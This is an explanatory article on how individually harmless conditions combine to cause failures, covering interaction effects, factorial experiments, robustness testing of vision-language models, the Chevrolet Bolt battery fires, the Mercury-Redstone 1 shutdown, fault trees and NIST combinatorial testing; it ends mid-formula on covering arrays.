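# How combinations of individually harmless features cause failures in machine learning and other engineered systems

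## What it means for harmless features to fail together

Some engineered systems can tolerate each of several conditions separately but fail when those conditions occur together. Engineers have seen such failures in batteries, telephone networks and cars, and researchers now find them in machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Statisticians call this pattern interaction, and they have designed experiments to detect it since the 1920s.

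For example, a kitchen circuit may have a breaker that cuts the power when the current exceeds 20 amps. A kettle and a portable heater each draw 12 amps, so either runs without trouble, but together they draw 24 amps and trip the breaker. Neither appliance has a defect, and an inspector who tested them one at a time would pass both.

A feature here means any condition of a system or its input that can be present or absent, or take several values. Examples include the heater in the circuit, a flaw in a battery cell, a software setting, fog in a photograph, the age group of the person photographed, and a change that a company makes to a chatbot. The baseline is the stated starting condition for the tests, which in the circuit example is a circuit with nothing switched on. A feature is harmless in isolation if adding it alone to the baseline causes no failure by a stated test. A joint failure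 is a failure that occurs when several features are present, even though each is harmless in isolation.

"Harmless" therefore means little until someone states the baseline, the test and the pass mark. If a toaster drawing 9 amps is already on, the baseline has changed, and adding the kettle alone trips the breaker. The test matters too, because an inspector who watches only the breaker will pass an appliance that slowly scorches its socket. Changing the pass mark also changes the result. A 25-amp breaker would prevent the joint failure, and a 10-amp breaker would turn it into two single failures. Finally, a bare "pass" leaves out the margin. The kettle passed with 8 amps to spare, and anyone who recorded that would have had warning of the joint failure.

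### Additive failures and interaction failures

The circuit fails because the effects of its features add up. Other joint failures can't be predicted by adding the separate effects. A tester can tell the two kinds apart by recording a quantity instead of just pass or fail. For a model that picks one answer from several, a useful quantity is the margin, which is the score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives the highest-scoring wrong answer. The model answers wrongly when the margin is below 0. Suppose the margin is 3.0 on a clear image and the two features are fog and blur. The table shows two invented cases.

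| Case | Neither | Fog alone | Blur alone | Both | Sum predicts | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive failure | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Interaction failure | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 2.0 | −2.4 |

In the additive case each feature costs the model 1.8. Two such losses take 3.0 down to −0.6, which is exactly what happens. In the interaction case each feature costs only 0.5, so the sum predicts a comfortable 2.0, and the model nevertheless ends at −0.4. The interaction contrast measures the gap between the two features' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

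contrast = margin with both − margin with fog − margin with blur + margin with neither

For the additive case this is −0.6 − 1.2 − 1.2 + 3.0 = 0, and for the interaction case it is −0.4 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 3.0 = −2.4.

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) applies this arithmetic to vision-language models, which produce an answer from an image and a text. It counts a joint failure as an interaction failure if the sum of the separate effects still predicts a right answer, and as an additive failure otherwise. The tests found both kinds. Under this rule, a nonzero contrast is not enough to make a failure an interaction failure. If fog alone and blur alone each give 1.2 and the two together give −2.0, the contrast is −1.4, but the failure is additive because the sum already predicted a failure at −0.6. A contrast can also be positive. If fog and blur together gave 0.5 in that example, their effects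 would partly cancel and the predicted failure would not occur.

A tester who records the margins from single-feature tests can predict an additive failure without running the combination, but even careful records of those tests won't reveal an interaction failure.

Classifying a failure takes four measurements under otherwise identical conditions: the baseline, each feature alone, and both features together. The first three are the matched controls. Without them, a tester who sees a failure under fog and blur can't tell whether fog alone would have caused it. For some systems, the tester must also check whether the correct answer has changed. Duan and colleagues point out that an edit to a picture and an edit to a question may each preserve the correct answer but change it when combined, in which case a change in the model's answer is not a failure.

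Whether effects are additive depends on the scale of measurement. Frank Yates's *Complex Experiments* (1935) says that the experimenter adopts the additive rule for convenience rather than deriving it from the data. West Virginia University's statistics notes likewise attribute some interactions to the scale on which the response is measured. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) considers a model that stays correct on 90% of inputs under one disturbance and on 80% under another. If the disturbances act independently, the rates multiply and the model should be correct on 72% of inputs under both. Adding the losses, from a baseline of 100%, predicts 70% instead. The same independent disturbances therefore show a small interaction in percentages but none in logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding.

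Rescaling could remove even the interaction in the table. The margin falls by 0.5 with one feature and by a further 2.9 with the second, and a scale stretched near the top could make those two steps equal. Some of Box's colleagues held that analysts could transform interactions away, and Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, gives a counterexample from rabbit breeding. An empty hutch, a doe alone and a buck alone each yield no young, but a doe and a buck together yield eight. The first three results are identical on any scale, so neither rabbit has an effect alone, and the fourth result cannot be the sum of their separate effects. In milder cases, whether an effect counts as an interaction does depend on the scale, and an analyst ought to state which scale was used. The joint failure does not depend on the scale, because the system still passed three tests and failed the fourth.

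### One feature at a time, or several together

One-at-a-time testing, which changes a single feature from the baseline in each test, remains common. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers, most of which examined how the output of a mathematical model responds to its inputs, and found that about a third varied the inputs one at a time. The paper lists several reasons for the habit. When only one input moves, any change in the output must come from that input. Modellers also trust their baseline and dislike straying far from it. Finally, moving more inputs together makes the model more likely to crash or misbehave, which puts modellers off but is useful when the aim is to find faults.

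Varying one input at a time is adequate when a model is linear, because each input then has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Saltelli and colleagues could establish linearity for fewer than one in ten of the models they reviewed. For the rest, they explain the problem geometrically, developing a proof from *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. Three inputs can be represented as the three directions of a cube, with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input to its limit leads to the middle of a face, so all the points the search can reach lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. In three dimensions, the sphere fills about half the cube. In ten dimensions, it fills less than 0.25% of the space, and the rest goes unexplored. Most of the unexplored space may be safe, but it includes the corners, where a joint failure would be most likely because several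 inputs are extreme at once.

In *The arrangement of field experiments*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1926) recommended that agricultural researchers vary treatments together instead of one at a time. Researchers in the field used to repeat that one should ask Nature only one question at a time, but Fisher argued that "if we ask her a single question, she will often refuse to answer". He and Yates later called this kind of experiment, which includes every combination of the chosen values, a factorial design.

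Yates explained the trouble with separate trials through an imagined quarrel between two researchers. One tests fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, and the other compares varieties under a single standard dressing. After three years the second announces that a different variety is much better, so the fertiliser results now describe a plant that nobody will grow. The first can reply that the variety trials used a dressing that nobody will recommend. Each has tested only at the other's old baseline. An experiment that combines the two settles the quarrel and also makes better use of the land. With 24 plots, separate comparisons might leave 8 untreated, give 8 nitrogen and give 8 potash, so each treatment is judged by comparing 8 plots with 8. If the same 24 plots are divided among the four combinations of nitrogen and potash, the effect of nitrogen is measured by comparing 12 plots with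 12, and the potash comparison uses all 24 again.

Yates's own figures from an experiment on peas illustrate the contrast. Six plots under each treatment yielded a total of 317.3 pounds with neither fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen alone added 47.8 pounds and potash alone reduced the yield by 9.8, so the yield with both would be 355.3 if the two effects simply added. The actual yield was 28.2 pounds lower. (Yates halves this figure by convention, so that he can estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effects.) The difference was not statistically significant, given how much the plots varied. The contrast includes the errors of all four measurements, so in a noisy system a single bad result on a combination proves little. Still, Yates noted that if the effect were real, a researcher who tested nitrogen only on ground already treated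 with potash would have seen a gain of 19.6 pounds and called it trivial.

Box describes a large interaction found at the bearing manufacturer SKF. Christer Hellstrand varied the heat treatment, the cage that holds the balls, and the osculation, which is how closely the groove of the outer ring fits the balls. The cage made little difference. Averaged over the two cages, relative bearing life was 18 with neither of the other changes, 21 with the heat treatment alone, 23 with the osculation alone and 106 with both. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline predicts only 26. Each change had looked hardly worth making by itself. The combination was a success, but a joint failure follows the same arithmetic with the sign reversed. Manufacturers had produced such bearings for decades without finding this improvement, and Box thinks the most likely reason is that engineers had changed one thing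 at a time.

For k on/off features, a factorial design that tests every combination needs 2^k tests, whereas testing one feature at a time needs only k + 1, including the baseline.

| On/off features (k) | Baseline and each alone (k + 1) | Adding every pair | Every combination (2 to the power k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

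Features with several values produce even more combinations. Arif and colleagues count 216 for just three image disturbances at six levels each, including zero, and 916 if the order of application matters. Only 16 of the 216 involve no disturbance or a single one.

The middle column suggests a compromise in which testers cover small combinations and skip large ones. A t-way combination is a set of specific values for t features, and t is its order. Testers can cover all combinations of a low order with few tests by using a covering array, a set of tests in which each combination appears at least once. The compromise is safe only if no failure requires a larger combination, but three features can pass alone and in every pair and still fail as a trio, just as two can pass alone and fail as a pair.

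### Why a learned model is hard to predict from its parts

Nobody needs to test the combination on the kitchen circuit, because physics guarantees that the currents add. No similar law governs how a learned model combines features. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a program changes during training until the function's outputs match the known answers on a large set of examples. For a classifier, this produces a decision boundary between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get another, and no engineer chooses where that boundary lies.

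The training examples determine the boundary only where there are enough of them. Suppose the training photographs for a lane detector include thousands of foggy roads and thousands of blurred ones, but hardly any that are both. Many settings of the model's parameters will handle the two large groups correctly but give different results on roads that are both foggy and blurred. Training does little to favor one of these settings over another, because mistakes on such rare inputs barely change the total error. Which setting results depends on the model's design and partly on chance. Arif and colleagues also give the example of a lane detector that might cope with fog or motion blur alone but fail under both, and they observe that the simplest robustness tests vary one such disturbance at a time.

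There is some direct evidence that rare pairings cost accuracy. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), researchers studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each pair of words they compared how often the two appeared together in the training captions with how often they would by chance, given how common each word was. This ratio, in logarithms, is the pair's pointwise mutual information:

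PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Dividing by the individual frequencies matters because otherwise CLIP might do badly on a rare pair only because one of its members was rare. On synthetic images of many different pairs, CLIP's accuracy rose almost linearly with the ratio (a correlation of 0.97), and the gap between the top and bottom 5% of pairs was 14%. CLIP was worse at recognising familiar objects when they appeared in unusual pairs. However, the images were synthetic, and words in captions are only a proxy for objects in pictures.

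Other results suggest that performance on combinations is more predictable. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never occur together in its training data, though each occurs there separately. How often the individual objects appeared in the training data predicted how well CLIP did on the new combinations. The two findings are compatible, because a model can do much better when the parts are common in its training data and still do worse when their pairing is unusual. Behaviour on the parts is therefore evidence about behaviour on the whole, and sometimes good evidence, but doesn't determine it.

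Arif and colleagues found much the same for larger combinations. They trained a second, simpler model on tests with one or two disturbances and used it to predict the outcome of tests with three or four, across five image and language tasks. The error in the aggregate pass rate stayed under 7%. That is accurate enough to estimate a model's overall performance, and it saves most of the work of testing. It is less useful for judging a particular combination, because the average can be right even when a few combinations fail far more often than predicted.

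## The Chevrolet Bolt battery fires and the Mercury-Redstone shutdown

General Motors traced a series of fires in its Chevrolet Bolt electric car to two manufacturing defects present in the same battery cell. Sixty years earlier, a Mercury-Redstone rocket shut down its engine a moment after liftoff, although no part was broken. Engineers have developed different methods to search for combinations of defects and for harmful combinations of working parts.

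### Two defects in one cell

The Bolt's battery pack contains 288 flat cells. Each cell holds a stack of negative electrodes (anodes) and positive electrodes (cathodes). Between them is a separator, a thin porous plastic film that lets lithium ions through but keeps the electrodes from touching. A metal tab carries current from each electrode out of the cell. In August 2021 General Motors (2021) named the two defects as a torn anode tab and a folded separator. NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, closed an investigation with *Electric Vehicle Battery Fires* (2022), which attributes the fires to an internal short circuit caused by these defects and counts 24 reported fires and one injury. In such a short, current flows straight from one electrode to the other and heats the cell. Once the cell is hot enough, its materials react and release more heat, which can ignite the cells around it.

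autoevolution's *GM Halts Chevy Bolt EV Production and Will Give Old Ones More* offers an explanation of how each defect might contribute. A torn tab can leave a loose piece of copper that bridges the electrodes. A folded separator may leave the electrodes in contact, or hold them at uneven distances so that lithium collects as metal on the anode instead of entering it, a process called plating. The need for both defects would make sense if a sound separator usually blocks the loose copper, and if a fold usually does no harm until something crosses the gap. But autoevolution concludes that either defect alone could cause trouble.

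Charging is another condition. General Motors reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021) that the problem "appears to be aggravated" when owners routinely drain the battery deeply and then charge it to full. A full anode has little room for more lithium, which makes plating more likely, and a full cell has more energy to release. Owners control this, so GM asked them to stop charging at 90% and to recharge before the range fell below about 70 miles.

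It is hard to check whether each defect is harmless in isolation. Engineers would have to compare cells with only a torn tab and cells with only a folded separator against cells with both, charging and draining them all in the same way. NHTSA asked the companies to assess the failure mechanism, but LG Energy Solution's *LGES Response to PE 20-016 Information Request* (2021) refers the regulator to a confidential file, LG Electronics (2021) redacted its answer, and the answer from General Motors (2021) is missing from the public copy.

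Hyundai's experience gives some reason to doubt GM's account. NHTSA's *LGES High Voltage Battery Failures* (2022) records that Hyundai attributed the fire risk in some of its electric cars, which also used LG cells, to a single defect, a folded anode tab on which plated lithium could touch the cathode. LG Energy Solution denied that this was the cause, according to InsideEVs' *Hyundai Confirms Kona Electric Fires Cause*. The case does not refute GM's account, because Hyundai's cells came from a different plant, in Nanjing, and the defect Hyundai blamed was a folded tab rather than a torn one.

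### Why one recall was not enough

GM recalled Bolts three times in under a year. The second recall included every car from the first.

| Recall | Cars in the US | Cause given | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 50,932 | Unknown at first, then "one or more" cell defects | Charge limit, later diagnostics and software |
| July 2021 | 57,414, after an extension in August | Two defects in the same cell | New battery modules |
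| August 2021 | 52,417 | Two defects in the same cell | New modules, later diagnostic software for most cars |

General Motors' *High Voltage Battery May Melt or Burn* (2020), the form for the first recall, lists 12 reported fires, five of which GM had confirmed as battery fires. GM knew the charge level in four of those five, and it was high in all four. The investigators had therefore identified high charge as an aggravating condition before they found the defects, and they could limit charging to 90% while they kept looking. They had also noticed that the cars used the same cell design, made at one LG plant in Ochang, South Korea.

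By April 2021, General Motors was blaming "rare, latent" defects in those cells (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-701*, 2021). Dealers ran diagnostics, replaced the modules that failed them, and installed software to watch for changes in a module's performance. According to General Motors' *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* (2021), the company learned in July of fires in two cars that had already received this remedy. It traced one fire to the battery and could not inspect the other car. The diagnostics would not catch a defective cell that performs normally until shortly before it shorts, and they may have missed the cell behind the battery fire for that reason.

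Engineers from GM and LG identified the two defects on 21 July 2021. Five days later, GM learned of a fire in a Bolt outside the recall. According to General Motors' *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-650* (2023), the company had set the recall's scope using LG's data, which indicated that the defect was specific to the recalled cars. Meanwhile, LG was taking apart cells of other designs and from other plants, including some new cells, and found that they could also have both defects. GM then recalled every remaining Bolt.

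The absence of fires outside the first recall had never been strong evidence that the other cars were safe. Five confirmed fires among 50,932 cars is about one per 10,000. If the roughly 7,000 American cars from 2019 that GM had left out had equally bad cells, they would still produce fewer than one fire on average. Taking apart unburned cells was a much better test, because an inspector can find defects that have not caused a fire.

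Fortune's *GM will spend $1 billion to recall all Chevy Bolts* (2021) reports that the last recall added about 73,000 cars worldwide to an earlier 69,000, for a total of about 142,000. In October 2021 General Motors (2021) put its charges for the recalls at $2.0 billion and expected LG Electronics to cover $1.9 billion. GM later returned to diagnostics for most of the newer cars, with software that checks for defective modules and limits charging in the meantime. This remedy depends on the software working, and Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2021* (2024) lists a recall of 72 repaired cars whose software might fail to detect defective modules. Justia also lists a recall of 107 cars on which the installation may have failed.

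### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of events can cause a given accident. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works downwards, asking at each step what would be enough to cause the event above. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The branches end in basic events, such as a torn tab, which the analyst does not break down further.

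A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the accident. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that would not cause the accident. A minimal cut set with one event is a single point of failure, and one with several events describes a joint failure. By GM's account, a torn tab and a folded separator in the same cell form a minimal cut set of two events. If the fire also needs a full charge, the set has three.

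Two events in a cut set may still have one origin. Greg Less, technical director of the University of Michigan's Battery Lab, suspected that this was true of the Bolt. In Tech Newsday's *GM Recalls Chevrolet Bolt After Fires In Models*, he guesses that part of a robot occasionally caught the tab and the separator while handling the cell. BEST Magazine's *Faults found lithium ion battery packs no remedy identified* reports that GM did not yet know what in the manufacturing process caused the defects, so Less's idea was a hypothesis. It is easy to write as a fault tree. Let T be a tab that tears by itself, S a separator that folds by itself, and M a machine that damages both:

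both defects = (T or M) and (S or M) = M or (T and S)

M appears in both brackets, so M alone is enough to make a cell dangerous. The minimal cut sets are {M} and {T, S}. An analyst who left M out would wrongly conclude that a dangerous cell always needs two separate factory mishaps.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each defect occurs in one cell in a thousand. If the defects are independent, the probability that a cell has both is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. Now suppose that a tenth of the cases of each defect come from M. Then M has a probability of 0.0001, each defect arises separately with a probability of 0.0009, and

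P(both) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001

That is about a hundred times the independent figure. In 142,000 Bolts, which hold about 41 million cells, the independent figure would mean about 41 cells with both defects, and the higher figure about 4,100. Nearly all the risk now comes from M, so halving the number of separators that fold without M would barely reduce it. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.1, the beta factor. They have to estimate it from records of past failures, which are scarce for rare events.

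GM's filings allow a rough check on whether the two defects occurred independently. In all of them, GM estimated that 1% of the recalled cars have the defect. Each car has 288 cells, so that means about one cell in 29,000 has both defects. If the defects were independent and equally common, each would have to occur in about 0.6% of cells, and a typical car would contain one or two cells with a torn tab and as many with a folded separator. GM called both defects rare, which fits better with a shared cause. The check is weak, though, because GM gave the same 1% estimate before it knew the cause. If the true share of defective cars were much lower, the defects could be both independent and rare.

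### An engine shutdown with no broken part

NASA launched Mercury-Redstone 1 from Cape Canaveral on 21 November 1960 as an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule that would later carry the first American into space. The engine lit and the rocket rose about 10 centimetres. Then the engine shut down, and the rocket settled back on the pad, upright and still loaded with propellant.

Two cables connected the base of the rocket to the ground equipment and pulled out as it rose. One carried control signals, and the other supplied power and connected the rocket's circuits to electrical ground, which gave their currents a return path. The control cable was supposed to come out first. For this launch, the crew had used a longer control cable made for the military Redstone missile and had clamped it to take up the extra length. The clamping did not work as planned, and the control cable came out about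 29 milliseconds after the power cable. During that interval, current that had lost its normal return path flowed through the relay for normal engine shutdown and back to the ground equipment along the control cable. The relay responded to this current as designed and shut down the engine.

| | Power and ground cable attached | Power and ground cable out |
|---|---|---|
| **Control cable out** | Intended moment during liftoff: engine runs | Flight: engine runs |
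| **Control cable attached** | On the pad: engine runs | Engine shuts down |

Three of the four states are safe, and every successful launch passes through all three. If the baseline is the intended moment during liftoff when the control cable has detached but the ground is still connected, then neither an attached control cable nor a missing ground affects the engine by itself. Together they shut it down, which makes this an interaction failure.

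The capsule then began its sequence for the end of powered flight. The escape tower, a small rocket meant to pull the capsule clear in an emergency, fired and flew off without it. Because the tower was gone and the altitude was low, the parachutes came out. They hung down the side of the rocket, where a strong wind could have filled them and pulled it over. The launch team waited until the next day for the batteries to run down and the liquid oxygen to boil off. NASA later added a ground strap long enough to stay connected until the other connections had separated. Four weeks after the failed launch, it flew the same capsule successfully on another Redstone.

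Failure mode and effects analysis, the usual way to review parts, would have had trouble with both cases. An analyst makes a table of each part, each way it can fail and the effect of that failure, normally assuming that everything else works. For the Bolt, one row would cover a torn tab in a cell with a sound separator, and another a folded separator in a cell with a sound tab. If GM is right, neither defect causes a fire on its own, and the table would have no row for the two together. For the Redstone, the tables would list ways for the relay and the wiring to break, but neither broke. A careful analyst might have added a row for a control cable that separates late, but that failure would have looked harmless unless the analyst also traced where the current would go after the ground connection was lost.

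### Searching for unintended paths

Engineers call such a route a sneak circuit, meaning a path in the design that causes an unwanted function or blocks a wanted one without any part failing. Boeing developed sneak circuit analysis for NASA in the late 1960s, during the Apollo programme. Analysts work from detailed wiring records because a simplified diagram shows only the paths the designer had in mind. A computer traces every connection from power to ground, and the analysts redraw the result as small networks with power at the top and ground at the bottom. They look for a few basic shapes in these networks and work through a checklist of questions for each. In an H-shaped network, for example, they ask whether current could flow along the crossbar in either direction.

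A common teaching example is a car whose radio plays in pulses when the ignition is off. The ignition switch feeds both the radio and, through a switch at the pedal, the brake lights. The hazard flasher feeds the same lights straight from the battery. If the driver has left the radio on, switches on the hazard lights and presses the brake, current from the flasher runs backwards through the brake switch and into the radio. The brake switch is the crossbar of the H-shaped circuit. Neither the hazard lights nor the brake pedal alone starts the radio.

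Besides sneak paths, analysts look for sneak timing, in which functions occur in an unexpected order, and for displays and labels that could mislead an operator. Mercury-Redstone 1 involved both a path and its timing, so the analyst must consider each order in which the connectors might separate. This analysis is laborious and requires nearly final wiring records, and changes are expensive by the time those records exist. Analysts also normally assume that parts work, so the method would not have found the Bolt's torn tabs.

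### Can reliable parts make an unsafe system?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that engineers wrongly treat safety as a matter of reliability. She contends that parts can all meet their specifications and still cause an accident through their interactions. An unreliable part also need not be dangerous if it fails safely.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the legs produced a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and that the software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software each worked as specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the analyst lists the commands in a system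 and asks whether each would be dangerous if it were missing, if it were given at all, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. Without first discovering how a normal shutdown command could occur just after liftoff, an analyst could use this method to conclude that the Redstone must not accept one then.

Defenders of component-based analysis reply that Leveson defines it too narrowly. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), written by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes a failure from a fault. A relay that closes at the wrong time because it received a wrong command has not failed, but its closing is a fault and belongs in the tree. The Redstone's relay fits this description closely. A fault tree could therefore have included the shutdown if an analyst had thought to ask what might send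 current through that relay. Leveson's questions prompt an analyst to think of the wrong command, but the analyst still has to trace the wiring to find its source.

Another reply is that a specification that allows an accident is itself defective. The Mars lander's system-level requirements included ignoring brief false signals, but the software's own requirements omitted this. To that extent the dispute is about words. The distinction still matters in practice, because a team that tested the software only against its own specification would have passed it.

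Defenders also value fault trees for their probabilities, which engineers use to choose between designs and to show regulators that a risk is low enough. Leveson's method doesn't produce probabilities, and she doubts that anyone can put a meaningful one on a design error or a software mistake. The battery calculation supports some of her caution, since one assumption about a shared cause changed the answer by a factor of a hundred. But the calculation is also useful, because it gives the factory a reason to look for the machine before spending money on folded separators.

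Few studies have compared the methods directly. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied failure mode and effects analysis and Leveson's method to the same collision avoidance system for cars, and the two gave similar results. This is evidence against the view that a review organised by parts must miss what Leveson's method finds, though a comparison on one system cannot show which method would find more in a different design.

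## How many conditions a software failure needs

An analyst drawing a fault tree can include only the dangerous combinations they think of. Software testers can also try combinations that nobody has thought of, because rerunning a program takes little effort. They can't try them all, so they have to decide how many conditions to combine. In 1999 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for an answer by counting how many conditions each recorded failure had needed.

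One of the failures involved a ventilator that, according to its manufacturer, could fail when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the total flow was less than 2.2 litres per minute. Richard Kuhn of NIST, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, sketches how code could produce such a failure. The program enters one block of code only when the altitude is 0, and within that block it reaches a faulty instruction only when the flow is below 2.2. A test misses the fault if it uses altitude 0 with a higher flow, or a low flow at any other altitude. A failure in code like this is an interaction failure because neither setting does any harm by itself.

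### The failure records

The ventilator comes from the oldest set of records. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001), Wallace and Kuhn examined 383 software-related recalls of medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration recorded between 1983 and 1997. None of the failures had caused a death or serious injury. The descriptions were often so brief that they could identify the type of fault for only 342 recalls and the number of conditions for only 109. Three of those 109 failures needed more than two conditions. The most complicated needed four: the device had given a demand dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump time, and the battery was charged.

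In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (2002), Kuhn and Reilly reviewed bugs from the public databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. They included all 194 Mozilla bugs marked as critical, fixed and verified, and 171 bugs from an older Apache database. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports for a system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that collects and stores scientific data. Those errors were found during development and integration testing, before the system was complete.

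*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) lists these results alongside figures for network security software from K. Z. Bell's work at North Carolina State University. For each number of conditions, the table gives the share of failures that needed that many or fewer.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
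| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of joint failures is 100% minus the figure in the first row. It is about a third for the medical devices and the NASA database, and well over half for the other three sets.

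Most software failures need one or two conditions, progressively fewer need three or more, and the maximum is small. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that no one had yet found a failure that needed more than six conditions.

The rule probably holds because programmers write simple conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* counts the variables in 7,685 branching conditions from avionics software. About 74% of the conditions test a single variable and 98% test three or fewer, although one tests 19. Most failures needed more conditions than a typical branch contains, presumably because a faulty instruction can be nested inside several branches, as in Kuhn's sketch of the ventilator.

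The differences between the columns may reflect how much each system had already been used. Kuhn estimates tens of testers for the NASA database, hundreds of users for a medical device, tens of millions for the browser and the server, and hundreds of millions for the network protocols. The share of single-condition failures falls roughly as these numbers rise. He suggests that testing and use first remove the faults that are easy to trigger, leaving those that need more conditions. If so, the table's averages understate how many conditions failures need in software that millions of people have already used.

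### Reasons to doubt the limit of six

The uncounted cases matter most for the medical devices. Wallace and Kuhn could count the conditions in only 109 of 342 cases, and 106 of those (97%) needed one or two. If the other 233 all needed more than two, the share needing one or two would fall to 31%. The true share is probably higher, but the records alone aren't enough to rule that out.

The missing cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. An engineer who can't reproduce a failure usually can't say what caused it, and a failure that needs seven conditions is hard to reproduce. The browser sample also included only bugs that had been fixed. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that users and developers may have been finding the easier bugs. On the other hand, they note that Apache reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings, of which perhaps only one or two mattered, so some of the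 six-condition failures may have needed fewer.

Even complete records of this size could not establish a firm maximum for the number of conditions. When something has not happened in n independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate at about 3/n, which is 1.8% for the 171 server reports. About 3.6% of the server failures needed six conditions, so it would not be very surprising if another 1% needed seven.

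The records are also old. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page updated in 2024, still traces the rule to studies from 1999 to 2004, but it also cites later case studies in which testing every four-way to six-way combination found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. These case studies avoid the problem of undiagnosed failures, but exhaustive testing is possible only when the inputs have few combinations.

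In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects. They found that the proportion of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. This supports testing combinations but does not settle how many conditions a failure needs, for which they cite the older NIST studies.

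The clearest contrary result comes from software that controls trains. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) describes tests on programs in which researchers had deliberately planted faults. Tests of all pairs found 52% of the faults on average, tests of all triples 57%, and tests of all four-way combinations 60%. The authors conclude that faults may involve more conditions than earlier work suggested. They also raise another explanation, which is that the tests may have left out a necessary condition altogether, because these programs respond to timing and to continuous values. The small gains from testing larger combinations fit that explanation, since combining more of the wrong features would not help.

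### How a covering array works

If the rule holds for a system, a covering array of low order should find nearly all of its failures. The array needs few tests because each test sets a value for every feature and so covers many combinations at once.

Three on/off switches, A, B and C, form three pairs. Each pair has four possible settings, which makes 12 two-way combinations. The array has four rows, one for each setting of A and B together, with C off where A and B match and on where they differ.

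| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

You can check this by hiding any one column. The other two contain off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on exactly once each, so the four tests cover all 12 combinations.

One-at-a-time testing from a baseline with everything off would also take four tests: the baseline and each switch on by itself. These tests cover only nine of the 12 combinations and miss the three with two switches on, where a joint failure could occur.

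No test in the array turns on all three switches, so the array would miss a failure that needs all three. No test turns on just one switch either, so the array can find failures but lacks the matched controls needed to explain them. Suppose only test 2 fails. Each single setting in test 2 also appears in a test that passed, so no single setting is enough to cause the failure. If the cause is a pair, it could be A off with B on, A off with C on, or B and C both on. The tester can then run B alone and C alone. If both pass, the cause is B and C both being on.

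A larger example in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* has ten on/off settings. Trying every combination would take 1,024 tests. There are 120 ways to choose three of the settings, and each trio has eight possible values, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, so eight tests would be enough if none repeated a combination. Some repetition is hard to avoid, and the published array uses 13 tests. These cover every combination of up to three settings, but not every combination of four. Each test covers 210 four-way combinations, so 13 tests can cover at most 2,730 of the 3,360, leaving at least 630 untested.

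The number of combinations rises quickly as testers add features.

| On/off features | Pairs | Triples | Three-way value combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 960 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 9,120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 1,293,600 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 1,329,336,000 |

The number of tests in a covering array rises much more slowly. For n features with v values each, it is roughly proportional to

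v^t × log n

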